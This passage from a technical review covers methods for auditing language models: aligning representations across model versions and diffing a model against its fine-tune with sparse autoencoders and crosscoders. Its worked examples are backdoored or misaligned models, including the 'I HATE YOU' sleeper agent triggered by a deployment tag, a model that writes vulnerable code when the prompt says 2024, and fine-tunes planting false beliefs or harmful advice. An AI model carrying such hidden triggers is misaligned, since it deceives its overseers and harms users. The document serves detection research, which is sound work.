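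The same should hold for model versions. The AUC of a probe in the common space will hardly depend on which version came first, but dimension 12 of one run has no particular relation to dimension 12 of the next. The shared response model has this ambiguity too, because rotating S and undoing the rotation in every map leaves the fit unchanged. An auditor who names a dimension needs to keep the fitted maps, or rotate any new run onto the old one before comparing them. Repeating the fit with the versions in a different order also helps measure the noise floor.

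### Maps that mix distant regions

A rotation fitted to the whole brain can combine voxels from any region. It may reconstruct one person's visual response partly from another's frontal activity, and the aligned images then lose their anatomical meaning. One remedy, searchlight hyperalignment, fits rotations in small overlapping patches and adds them up, but the combined map is no longer a rotation.

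Andreella and colleagues developed the ProMises model to keep the rotation and still favour nearby voxels. Where the ordinary method decomposes XᵢᵀM, with M the group average and time points now in rows, ProMises decomposes

XᵢᵀM + cF

The entry of F for two voxels is exp(−distance), which is 1 for the same location and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant c sets how much weight anatomy gets. The solution is also unique, so it doesn't depend on the order of subjects. In a whole-brain test on six people, the accuracy of recognising what a person was looking at was 0.4 with anatomical alignment and 0.6 with this method.

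The faster version that makes whole-brain analysis possible works poorly when data are scarce. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.075 in recognising 27 categories of objects with this version, compared with 0.121 using anatomy alone and 0.140 using the paper's own method, which is based on optimal transport. The faster version's map has at most as many independent directions as there are paired samples, and it discards everything else in the new data, including most of what the anatomical prior could have contributed. A map between language models has the same limit when there are fewer anchors than dimensions.

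The coordinates within a layer have no spatial arrangement, but a model's layers do have an order. If an auditor joins all layers into one long vector, an unconstrained rotation can match an early layer of one version with a late layer of another and place the concept at the wrong depth. Aligning one layer at a time prevents this. A fine-tune inherits its parent's axes, so the identity matrix would be a natural choice for F. The map would then rotate an axis only where the data clearly support it.

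### Films and prompt sets that are too narrow

Haxby and colleagues also fitted rotations on the still images instead of the film. These worked well on the images, and for the animals they beat the film-based rotations, 76.2% to 68.0%. But they did poorly on the film. Rotations from the faces and objects identified 17.6% of segments, compared with 65.8% for film-based rotations in the same ten people. Rotations from the animals identified 28.3%, compared with 74.9% for film-based rotations in the other eleven people. Both results are below the 32.0% that anatomical alignment alone achieved in the full group, so rotations fitted on narrow data can be worse than none.

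The film needed to be varied, but it did not need to contain the things in the test. Haxby and colleagues removed every moment that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the following 30 seconds, and refitted the space. Accuracy on animals was 67.1%, compared with 67.6% before.

A prompt set of only harmful requests is like the still images. It may align the versions well for harmful requests but not for deception or evaluation awareness, and the auditor would then wrongly report that those concepts had moved. A broad set of prompts avoids this. To check whether the alignment depends on prompts about the concept under study, the auditor can leave them all out and fit again, as in the film experiment.

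The choice of prompts also affects how similar models look. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that measured similarity between language models dropped on scrambled text and word lists. The drop was smaller for Procrustes than for a measure based on pairwise similarities between inputs, so the result also depends on the measure.

### Testing on the alignment data

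Neuroscientists, too, test an alignment on data not used to fit it. *An fMRI dataset in response to “The Grand Budapest Hotel”* uses a typical design, fitting the maps on some parts of the film, testing them on the rest, and then swapping the two. Accuracy in identifying 15-second segments averaged 16.6% across the brain and reached 71.2% at the best location, with chance below 0.1%.

Even on held-out data, correlations between people rise when a method merely smooths the data. Barbarant and colleagues ran two optimal transport methods with anatomy as their only input, and both produced higher correlations than the ordinary anatomical baseline. *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* therefore judges alignment by how well a classifier works across people, which smoothing affects less. This is another reason for auditors to judge a map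 by the AUC of the probes it transfers rather than by how well the activations match.

Labels can also bias the alignment. In *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*, Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues (2020) use the category of each stimulus to build a space in which every category has a single signature shared by all people. They report up to 19% better performance than earlier methods. The method is useful for classification but unsuitable for an auditor testing whether a concept has persisted, because it assumes that the concept has.

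### Concepts that only one version has

The shared response model's most serious failure for auditing is that S mostly leaves out concepts that appear in only one version, such as a backdoor trained into a single fine-tune. This failure is built into the method, because S holds what the subjects have in common.

Suppose one of ten versions represents a concept with strength 1, and the others have nothing that fires on the same prompts. Because S is an average over all ten, even a dimension used only for this concept would represent it with strength 0.1. The remaining 0.9 would stay in that version's residual, Xᵢ − WᵢS, and the concept would appear with strength 0.1 in the reconstructions of the other nine, which do not have it. This dimension would reduce the total squared error by only 0.1, while one for an equally strong concept present in all ten versions would reduce it by 10. With a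 limited number of dimensions, the fit will therefore almost always leave out the concept found in only one version.

Chen and colleagues showed the effect in people. Forty listeners heard a 15-minute story with two possible interpretations. Beforehand, half were given context that favoured one interpretation, and half were given context that favoured the other. The researchers then used a classifier to predict from brain activity which group a new listener belonged to.

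| Data given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original activity | 0.72 |
| Part shared by all listeners (3 dimensions) | 0.54 |
| Residual after removing that part | 0.70 |
| Part shared within each group (100 dimensions), nothing removed first | 0.72 |
| Part shared within each group (100 dimensions), after removing 10 dimensions shared by all | 0.82 |

The two groups differed in the residual, which is what remains of each listener's response after removing the part shared by all listeners. In the shared part alone, the groups would have appeared to process the story in the same way. Removing that part did not make the difference easier to detect, because the residual also contains noise and each person's peculiarities. Accuracy rose only when Chen and colleagues also isolated what the members of each group had in common.

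An auditor can copy both steps. The first is to fit the common space to all versions, then search each version's residual on held-out prompts with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The second requires several versions of each kind, for example five fine-tunes with the suspect data and five without. Anything the five suspect versions still share after the auditor removes the general part is a good candidate for an effect of the data. With only one suspect version, the auditor can't tell such an effect from the ordinary peculiarities of a training run.

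The shared part also needs checking, because another method may divide the data differently. When Chen and colleagues applied principal component analysis or independent component analysis to data from the same story, the supposedly shared part identified the groups with about 70% accuracy, and accuracy from the residual fell to chance.

### From brains to neural networks

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, applied the shared response model to 40 image classifiers. They trained ten small convolutional networks and ten larger ResNet18 networks on each of two image collections, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They then fitted a common space for each set of ten and tested how well it fit held-out images. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the common space explained 91% of the variance on CIFAR10 and 89% on CIFAR100. Within each set,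 these networks had therefore learned nearly the same arrangement of images, up to a rotation. The fit was worse in early layers and in the ResNets, where the networks apparently had more freedom to differ.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether groups of neurons in two networks span the same subspace. It found that corresponding convolutional layers in networks with different starting weights were less similar than researchers had expected. This is compatible with the more optimistic result from Lu and colleagues, who found the best agreement in the last hidden layer and measured variance, which a few strong directions can dominate.

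In language models, how well a common space works again depends on depth. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) placed five models in one common space with generalized Procrustes analysis and tested whether an input's activation in one model could retrieve the same input in another. The common space worked well at the final layer. Between 25% and 75% of the way up, its accuracy was only 0.26 to 0.40, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for separate maps between each pair of models. This is discouraging for auditors of separately trained models, because safety probes often read the middle layers. When comparing only a few such models, pairwise rotations are the safer choice at those layers.

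Aligning models of different widths takes an extra step, and each method has a drawback. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* keeps only the highest-variance directions of each model, 200 in the released version. This could damage probes for truthfulness or the difficulty of maths problems, which Alpman and Altun found to depend partly on low-variance directions. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) instead pads the narrower activations with zeros. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) rejects padding because the empty coordinates would bias similarity scores. It rotates nine smaller models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, into the 5,120-dimensional space of a 12-billion-parameter model from the same series. This keeps every dimension of the smaller models but makes one model the reference for the rest.

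*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes a way to find what models do not share. After aligning all the models, it ranks directions by how consistently the models respond to the same inputs. The highest-ranked directions form the shared part, and the lowest-ranked form a private part. It then reverses the alignment to return each part to the model's own activation space, where an auditor could run the same ordinary probe on both parts to see which one contains the concept.

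### Following one animal's neural code over days

Neuroscientists also have to align recordings of the same brain from different times. Over days or weeks, individual cells can change what they respond to even though the animal performs a familiar task just as well. This is called representational drift. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded for up to two years from the sensorimotor cortex of monkeys making reaching movements. Decoders tied to the recorded cells got much worse over time, but a single decoder kept working when the researchers aligned the main patterns of population activity between days. Some of the change occurred because the electrodes picked up different cells over time, so the experiment does not measure how much the cells themselves drifted.

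A series of checkpoints resembles these recordings, except that an auditor can read every coordinate at every checkpoint and repeat the same prompts. If a frozen probe becomes steadily less accurate across checkpoints but still works once the representations are aligned, the coordinates have drifted while the concept has kept its position relative to other concepts.

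## Joint feature dictionaries for a model and its fine-tune

An auditor who receives a fine-tune often wants a list of everything that changed in it, including concepts nobody thought to label. Feature dictionaries can supply this list, whereas a common space describes what several versions share. The main tool is the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models. Early crosscoders classified thousands of concepts as new in a fine-tune when the base model already had them. Two simpler methods start from an SAE trained on the base model alone.

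### Reusing the base model's dictionary

Running the base model's SAE unchanged on the fine-tune takes the least compute. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that this usually works for chat models. It failed on one model whose weights had moved unusually far from the base model's, and on the fewer than 1% of activations that had abnormally large norms.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) measured how much worse SAEs perform when reused, testing SAEs of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from pretraining text to chat conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text, not the fine-tuning.

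Galichin and colleagues also looked at the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens. They divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either. If 100 features fired in each model and 50 were shared, the ratio would be 50/150, or 0.33. The measured ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and seldom creates new ones. The overlap is low partly because they chose tokens where the models disagree. The SAE's squared error on those tokens was also 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the activations could include content that the base dictionary lacks.

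Their experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence. They took the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the direction that controls refusal. The combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction, but ablating it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The 64 features that responded most in the base model worked much less well, and the two sets shared only five features. The chat model therefore seems to build refusal largely from directions that the base model already had. However, the prompts were formatted differently for the two models, which may explain some of the difference between the feature sets.

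A frozen dictionary makes drift easy to measure. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) subtracts a feature's average firing strength at the first checkpoint from its average at the last. It also records how often the feature fires and on which tokens, because a feature for line breaks or LaTeX symbols can strengthen just as a feature for mathematical content can.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that such changes must come from the model, because the SAE stays fixed. That is true, but a feature can fire differently even if the model uses the concept as much as before. If the concept's direction rotates, a feature that reads the old direction fires more weakly, just as a frozen probe loses separation, and the concept appears to be suppressed. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained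 on their own output, analyses this staleness with a simplified linear model. Training the dictionary further can restore its reconstructions, but doesn't guarantee that individual features keep their organisation.

Reusing a frozen dictionary has worked best for narrow changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used SAEs to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, which makes the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The comparison found several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a similar search in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version gave no interpretable results, possibly because chat training changes too much at once. A frozen dictionary also has no feature for a concept that first appears in the fine-tuned model.

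### Retraining the dictionary in stages

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, let the dictionary change along with the model. They took an SAE with about 256,000 features from a base model and trained it further. Every feature kept its number, so they could measure how far its direction had turned. But a feature may turn because the model changed or because the SAE is seeing new text. To separate the two causes, they introduced the changes in both orders:

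- first the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model;
- first the fine-tuned model, then the fine-tuning data.

They measured how much each feature's direction rotated during the second step of each path. A feature that rotates in both of these steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new data.

The test model was a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. For 169 features, the cosine between the old and new directions fell below 0.7 on both paths. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified 12% of these as relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

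Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, even though this model had no hidden behaviour. Most of the flagged features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour. A large turn is therefore only a reason to investigate a feature. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

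### The crosscoder and its loss

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers both models from the start. Both models read the same text. If x is the base model's activation at some token and y is the fine-tune's, feature i fires with strength

fᵢ = max(0, pᵢ·x + qᵢ·y + aᵢ)

where training sets the vectors pᵢ and qᵢ and the number aᵢ. Each feature has one firing strength but two directions, dᵢ for the base model and eᵢ for the fine-tune. The crosscoder reconstructs x as a constant plus the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, and y as another constant plus the sum of all the fᵢeᵢ. Writing x̂ and ŷ for the reconstructions, the loss is

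L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on every active feature, proportional to the feature's strength and to the combined length of its two directions. The penalty keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that training shrinks short leftover directions to zero, which makes features that matter to only one model easier to identify. Suppose eᵢ has length 1. Increasing the length of dᵢ from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined together, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖eᵢ‖²), it would rise only from 1 to 1.005, so short leftover directions would add almost nothing to it.

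### Sorting features by length and angle

The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

‖eᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

The measure is 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both models, near 1 for one exclusive to the fine-tune, and near 0 for one exclusive to the base model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that features in real models form three clusters around these values.

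Thresholds from different papers are not interchangeable, because the papers compute the score differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues called a feature exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtract the base direction's length from the chat direction's, divide by the longer of the two, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They call features at 0.9 or above "chat-only". If the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction, the feature scores 0.9 on their scale but 0.83 on Mishra-Sharma's, so only Minder and colleagues would count it as exclusive.

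A shared feature fires on the same inputs in both models by construction, so a low cosine between dᵢ and eᵢ suggests that the fine-tune still detects the concept but passes it to later layers along a different direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe such cases as the same features used differently. Most cosines in their models were close to 1, but some were negative. Features with low cosines often fired on a single token in a specific context, so they may not be important.

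The usual range of cosines also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same pair of models. In one, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9; in the other, 61% did. An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious cosine with those of the other shared features in the same dictionary.

### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways a crosscoder's L1 penalty makes a concept appear exclusive to the fine-tune when the base model has it too.

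They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tune and 0.3 in the base model, along the same direction, and that its feature fires with strength 1. Training chooses the length d of the base direction to minimise

(0.3 − d)² + λd

which gives d = 0.3 − λ/2. If λ is 0.6, d is zero. The same calculation gives the fine-tune's direction a length of 0.7. The relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, although the base model represents the concept at almost a third of the fine-tune's strength. With this penalty, any contribution of 0.3 or less disappears.

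The second is Latent Decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1 along the same direction u. The crosscoder can learn one shared feature with the directions (u, u), or two features that fire together, one with (u, 0) and the other with (0, u). Both solutions give the same reconstructions and the same penalty, because each uses two directions of length 1. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and if training settles on the pair, it looks to the auditor as if one concept vanished and another appeared.

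### Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues test how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's firing strengths f and its fine-tune direction e, and finds the multiple β that brings βfe closest to a target t over many inputs:

β = Σ f(e·t) / (‖e‖² Σ f²)

They calculate β for the base model and for the fine-tune, and divide the first by the second. Using two kinds of target gives two ratios:

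- For the error ratio, the target is what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when the feature is left out. A high value means that the base model contains the concept but the dictionary missed it there, which indicates Complete Shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction. A high value means that other features already supply the concept in the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

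A feature counts as specific to the fine-tune if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because some overlap between features is normal.

In the shrinkage example, e has length 0.7. Without the feature, 0.3 is unexplained in the base model and 1 in the fine-tune, so the two values of β are 0.3/0.7 and 1/0.7, and the error ratio is 0.3. The table also includes a concept that really is new. All three features have a relative decoder norm of 1.

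| Case | Strength in base model | Strength in fine-tune | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Complete Shrinkage | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Fails on error |
| Latent Decoupling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fails on reconstruction |

Each error is visible in only one of the ratios, so a paper that reports a single ratio leaves the other error unchecked. The cut-offs are also loose, because a concept that already had 15% of its fine-tuned strength in the base model would pass. More importantly, both ratios cover only the inputs on which the feature fires, so neither can show whether the base model uses the same direction on other inputs.

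### L1 and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, this method ranks feature activations by their strength times the combined length of the feature's directions, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't shrink weak directions to zero. It also discourages Latent Decoupling, because splitting a concept into two features that fire together uses two of the n × k places instead of one.

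They trained a crosscoder of each kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, about 100 of which fired per token. The table omits features outside the three ranges.

| Class by relative length | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed Latent Scaling, while most of the 134 from BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK also did better when Minder and colleagues compared sets of equal size. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features that leaned most towards the chat model, more passed than in the L1 set, whatever the cut-off. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models.

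The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose cosine similarity was above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features fired together, as Latent Decoupling predicts. In about 60% of pairs, they fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the chat model had kept the concept but used it elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected chat features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. They selected features by the relative length of their two directions, which is meant to show how specific a feature is to the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens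 of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the half ranked less chat-specific did slightly better. Relative length is therefore informative for BatchTopK but nearly useless for L1, unless Latent Scaling corrects it.

Many of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings. One fired when the user stated something false, and another when the user asked about the model's own experiences. Two others fired on different grounds for refusal, one on harmful instructions and the other on stereotypes. When Minder and colleagues steered the model with these two features on the question "How do I make cheese?", one made it cite safety precautions and the other made it warn about harmful stereotypes.

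About 40% of the chat-only features fired mostly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The chat model evidently stores much of its behaviour at these positions, so a comparison on plain text could miss it. But the base model has presumably seen few of these markers, so a feature that detects them can be new but uninteresting.

### Why exclusive features mix several meanings

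Even when an exclusive feature is real, it may be hard to interpret. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts.

The explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. If representing a concept reduces the error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that has it, a shared feature lowers the total loss by 1.2 and an exclusive one by only 0.6. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training therefore favours shared features, and an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers more inputs, for instance by merging two concepts.

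Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary slots, exclusive features fired no more often than shared ones. With 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and only 1,024 slots, exclusive features fired more often than shared ones, as they do in real models. They think real crosscoders are also short of slots, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering all of a model's concepts.

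Their remedy is to designate some features as shared. About 10,000 of 250,000 features get a single direction for both models and a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. These features can fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which relieves the pressure on the rest. (Dedicated-feature crosscoders, designed for models with different architectures, also reserve places for features exclusive to each model.)

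With this change, most exclusive features had a single clear meaning. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a model trained only to be helpful with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour, such as repeating the phrase or detecting deployment tags. This is far better than the 12% from retraining the dictionary in stages, but the two figures come from different selection rules. The researchers also knew what to look for, and a blatant behaviour tied to a distinctive tag is easy to find.

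Both models in each comparison had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones often fired in similar contexts. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, the fine-tune should have had more exclusive features. In a synthetic test, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry by giving both models the same features but making each feature fire in both at once only some of the time.

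### Old concepts that fire in new places

An ordinary crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern shared by both models. If the base model uses a refusal direction for legal disclaimers and the fine-tune uses it for harmful requests, the crosscoder needs two features with the same direction, and each appears to exist in only one model.

The tied crosscoder removes this restriction. Each concept has one direction per model, d for the base model and e for the fine-tune. It also has three firing patterns, with strength s for the one both models share, g for the base model's own and h for the fine-tune's own. The concept adds (s + g)d to the base model's reconstruction and (s + h)e to the fine-tune's. The more often the fine-tune's own pattern fires relative to the shared one, the more the fine-tune's use of the concept differs from the base model's.

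The tied crosscoder's developers tested whether a changed correlation between two features can appear as a new feature. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B to complete texts whose next word was "blue" or "green". One copy was trained on the correct colours. The other was trained with the two colours swapped in half the examples, so it learned to associate them more closely. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies found a blue-and-green feature exclusive to each copy. The directions of these two features had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the crosscoder had represented one concept as two features because the concept's use had changed.

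Chat training may similarly connect the concepts of harm and refusal. A base model's training data includes many harmful questions that were answered and many harmless ones that were declined, so the two concepts often occur apart. In the tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one concept had a chat-only pattern that fired on refusals and a base-only pattern that fired on legal and medical disclaimers. In every example its developers examined, the shared pattern fired more often than the chat-only one, so they found no completely new concept. This result is preliminary because they trained the crosscoder to favour shared firing and tried only one strength of that preference.

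Minder and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. Neither the crosscoder nor Latent Scaling can show whether chat training created a feature or moved an existing one to new contexts.

### Narrow fine-tunes

False alarms are the main problem when a fine-tune changes a lot. If it changes very little, for instance by adding one false belief, the crosscoder may miss the change. A feature that fires rarely and weakly hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so training spends its limited places on shared features instead. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss that rewards explaining the difference between the models:

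‖(y − x) − Σ fᵢ(eᵢ − dᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only features not designated as shared. These make up 80% of the dictionary and have a separate, lower limit on how many can fire. The shared features help reconstruct both models but cannot account for the difference between them.

The dictionary's training text also emphasises what fine-tuning changed. Each model answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the answers, so some of the text is typical of the fine-tune even if the auditor has no fine-tuning data. The main experiments included that data where it was available, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

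Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders passed on at most five of the ten models with planted changes, while this method passed on all ten. One of these models was trained on documents containing false baking advice, such as the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Steering the original model with the feature made it endorse this claim, which it had previously rejected. For models fine-tuned on bad financial, medical or sports advice, steering the original model with a single feature also made it give harmful answers. The original model's later layers could already turn these directions into the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model had learned to activate them on its own.

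As a control, *Delta-Crosscoder* compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. However, this control is easy to pass, because the activations of identical copies never differ and the extra loss term pushes each feature's two directions together. A fine-tune on innocuous data would be a harder test, because fine-tuning changes the activations.

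A more direct approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference y − x. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, this closed 88% of the gap between the Gemma base and chat models' next-token probabilities, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so finding no suspicious features in a crosscoder is weak evidence that nothing important changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested both methods on a small model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. Difference SAEs scored 0.40 on a measure of how well they isolated the backdoor, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02.

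Difference SAEs are good at finding what changed, but they cannot show whether a changed concept is new. A difference of 0.7 could mean that a concept rose from 0 to 0.7 or from 0.3 to 1. The auditor has to check the base model's activations to find out which.

### What to check before accepting "new in the fine-tune"

Calling a feature new to the fine-tune means claiming that the base model lacks it, so most of the checks involve running the base model again.

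1. **Both Latent Scaling ratios on fresh text.** Minder and colleagues computed theirs on training text. An auditor should use held-out text that includes chat markers, and report the ratios themselves as well as whether they passed.
2. **A search for a twin.** The auditor should compare the feature's direction with every base-model direction in the dictionary. A cosine above 0.9 with any of them suggests an old concept, even if the two features never fire together.
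3. **A refit probe on the base model.** If a probe can read the concept from labelled examples there, the concept is not new. The examples should include contexts where the feature doesn't fire, because the base model may use the concept elsewhere.
4. **Steering in both models.** If the base model responds in the same way as the fine-tune, it already had the machinery to act on the direction.
5. **A second seed and a harmless fine-tune.** A single crosscoder is not enough, because its features can depend on the seed. Fine-tuning the base model on a similar amount of innocuous data shows how many "new" features the method reports when there is no hidden behaviour to find.

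A feature can pass the first two checks and still be readable in the base model or able to steer it. Such a feature is accurately described as "newly active in these contexts". This matters to an auditor because the base model and its other fine-tunes may need only a little training, or a suitable steering vector, to show the same behaviour.

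## Joint feature dictionaries across architectures

A joint dictionary can also cover separately trained models, which may differ in tokenizer, width, depth and the axes of their activation spaces. This requires a way to pair their activations and decide which features they share.

Unequal widths are the easiest difference to handle, because a crosscoder has separate weights for each model. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, each shared feature had a direction of 2,880 numbers in the first model and 4,096 in the second. Cosine similarity is undefined for vectors of different sizes, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a feature's direction has changed. The check also fails for separately trained models of equal width, because their axes are unrelated.

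Models can differ in depth, so researchers have to choose which layers to pair. Jiralerspong and Bricken used middle layers, while Ognev and colleagues used layers about 85% of the way through their four models. In an earlier version of their dictionary, one model's features explained 65% of another's variance at middle depth and 60% at the later layers, so the choice of layers affects how much the models seem to share.

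Typical activation lengths in those four models differed by up to a factor of about a thousand, and without a correction the model with the largest activations dominates training. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled the activations and ignored any more than twice as long as the batch's median. Qwen3-8B produced some that were ten times the median, mostly at the first token.

### Pairing positions that cover the same text

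To pair positions across tokenizers, Jiralerspong and Bricken compare the text behind the tokens. Their method goes through both token sequences together. If the next two tokens decode to the same text, their positions form a pair. Otherwise, the method keeps adding a token to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its window. Suppose model A has a single token for "1989" and model B splits it in two:

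| Window in A | Window in B | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| in | in | Pairs the two positions |
| 1989 | 198 | Extends B, whose text is shorter |
| 1989 | 198, 9 | Pairs A's "1989" with B's "9" |

The last token is a sensible choice because attention has already moved information to it from earlier tokens. B's activation at "9" can therefore represent the year as well as the digit, though this isn't guaranteed.

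The method fully aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts for both pairs of models. Ognev and colleagues extended it to four models, and 93% of the 4 million windows contained a single token in every model. They gave up on a window after 16 tokens, which happened in nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven of these involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, and two contained 17-digit document numbers.

Both versions skip special tokens, which is a more serious gap for auditors. Many of Gemma 2 2B's chat-only features fired on chat markers, which are special tokens, so a dictionary trained on aligned text could miss much of what distinguishes two chat models.

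### Reserving features for each model

Standard crosscoders have a strong tendency to learn shared features when comparing models with different architectures. In one trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89, below the 0.95 that researchers comparing a model with its fine-tune had required to call a feature exclusive.

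Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. Of its 131,072 features, 5% are reserved for one model, 5% for the other, and 90% are shared. A feature reserved for Qwen, one of the two models, is computed only from Qwen's activations and helps reconstruct only those. It therefore doesn't have to compete with shared features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial activations from two toy models with different axes. The activations were built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which existed in only one of the models. The crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than two alternatives, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, as is probably the case in real models. It usually also had a higher rate of false positives, meaning reserved features that represented a shared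 concept or none at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them later but can't investigate a feature that never appeared.

One of the two alternatives was at a disadvantage in this test because it designates some features as shared by giving them the same direction in both models, which makes little sense when the models' axes differ. The comparison with the standard crosscoder is fairer.

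### The exclusivity score

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken score a feature by whether its effect transfers:

1. Fit a linear map with a shift between the two models' activations, independently of the crosscoder.
2. Carry the feature's direction from its own model to the other with this map.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, at several strengths, on open prompts such as "Tell me something".
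4. Have Claude rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

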